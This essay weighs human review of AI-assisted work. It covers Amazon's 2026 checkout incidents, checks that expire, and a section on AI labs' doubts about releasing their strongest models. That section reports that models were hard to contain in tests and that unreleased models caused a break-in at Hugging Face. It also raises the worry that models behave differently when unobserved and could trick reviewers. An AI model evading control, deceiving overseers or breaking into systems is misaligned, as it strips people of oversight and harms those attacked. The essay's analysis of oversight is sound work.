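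In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal note in which the senior vice president Dave Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop. The Decoder, drawing on the *Financial Times*, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer to sign off on every AI-assisted change. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It said that only one incident involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code.

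Treadwell's note and Amazon's denial may both be accurate, because extra friction for every change to the checkout system, whether a person or an AI wrote it, is not an approval rule for AI users. It would also be the better policy, since a checkout failure stops customers from paying whoever wrote the code. The sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes is harder to reconcile with the denial, so the peer review at AWS is the only one of the two tighter controls that Amazon has confirmed.

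Measures like these are easy to add after an accident, when everyone agrees that something must change. Removing one is harder because, as Herley pointed out, whoever does it takes the blame for any later accident. Each check also takes only a little of each person's time, so nobody has much reason to campaign against it. But twenty checks that each take ten minutes a week take up more than three hours of every employee's week. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that growing companies easily accumulate "a lot of bureaucracy that you may not see", according to Fortune (2025).

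People also tend to credit a new check for results it didn't cause. Suppose a certain kind of accident happens at random about once every two years. After one occurs, there is a 78% chance that no others will happen in the next six months, even if the company does nothing. A useless check added after the accident would therefore have a 78% chance of appearing to work.

A check with an expiry date ends on a set day unless its owner asks to renew it and can say what it has stopped and how many hours it has taken. Nobody has to take responsibility for removing it. Amazon's reported measures included something similar. According to NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems*, Treadwell described the new practices as temporary. The report dates from the start of the 90 days, so it doesn't cover whether they ended on time.

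Ninety days without another accident is too short a period to judge a check by, so its owner should rely on what it stopped, including errors planted to test it. For checks that guard against rare and irreversible losses, such as a second signature on deleting customer records, a yearly review is safer than an expiry date, because a check with an expiry date ends if its owner forgets to renew it. That risk is acceptable for checks on internal notes.

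### When low trust is the right answer

So far, the evidence has mostly supported giving agents more freedom on low-stakes, reversible work. The companies that build the most powerful models have a harder problem. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

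An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company may slow down or hold back even when that is costly. Anthropic had already delayed part of a recent model's training to allow more security work. In the replies Mills quotes, neither spokesperson disputes that the models are hard to control.

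Two dozen anonymous sources are not a representative sample, and people who are worried have more reason to talk to a reporter. Safety tests also try to provoke bad behaviour, so staff who run them see a model at its worst. But these employees have seen more of the evidence than outsiders have. Some of it is public. Mills writes that unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face.

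Low trust can be well calibrated, and so not distrust in Lee and See's sense, when a failure would be enormous or irreversible, when reviewers can't judge the work, or when good behaviour under observation is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The unreleased models may meet all three conditions. If a failure cost $1 billion, the formula would require 1.35 billion clean tasks before anyone could drop a $2 check, and those tasks would count only if the model behaved the same unobserved. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

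Having people sign off on everything these models do takes time and stops almost nothing if reviewers can't tell a harmful action from a harmless one. In that case, a laboratory with little trust in a model has to give it less access, use it for fewer things, or not use it at all until the evidence improves. This applies inside the laboratory too, because a model that writes the company's code and can reach its servers could do damage even if it is never sold, as the Anthropic spokesperson's remark implies.

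Holding models back also has drawbacks, many of them for outsiders. Unreleased models have already helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. One compromise Mills describes is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and give others access through products for business, science and mathematics. This limits what customers can do with the models, but does less to limit what the models might do inside the companies, where their access is widest.

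A company shouldn't conclude from the laboratories' doubts that its billing agent is dangerous, because the agent uses a different, weaker model with its own record. But the doubts are a good reason to be careful about upgrades. If the next version is much more capable, the 300 clean tasks will have been completed by its predecessor, so the programmer should expect to approve changes to the live database for a while longer.
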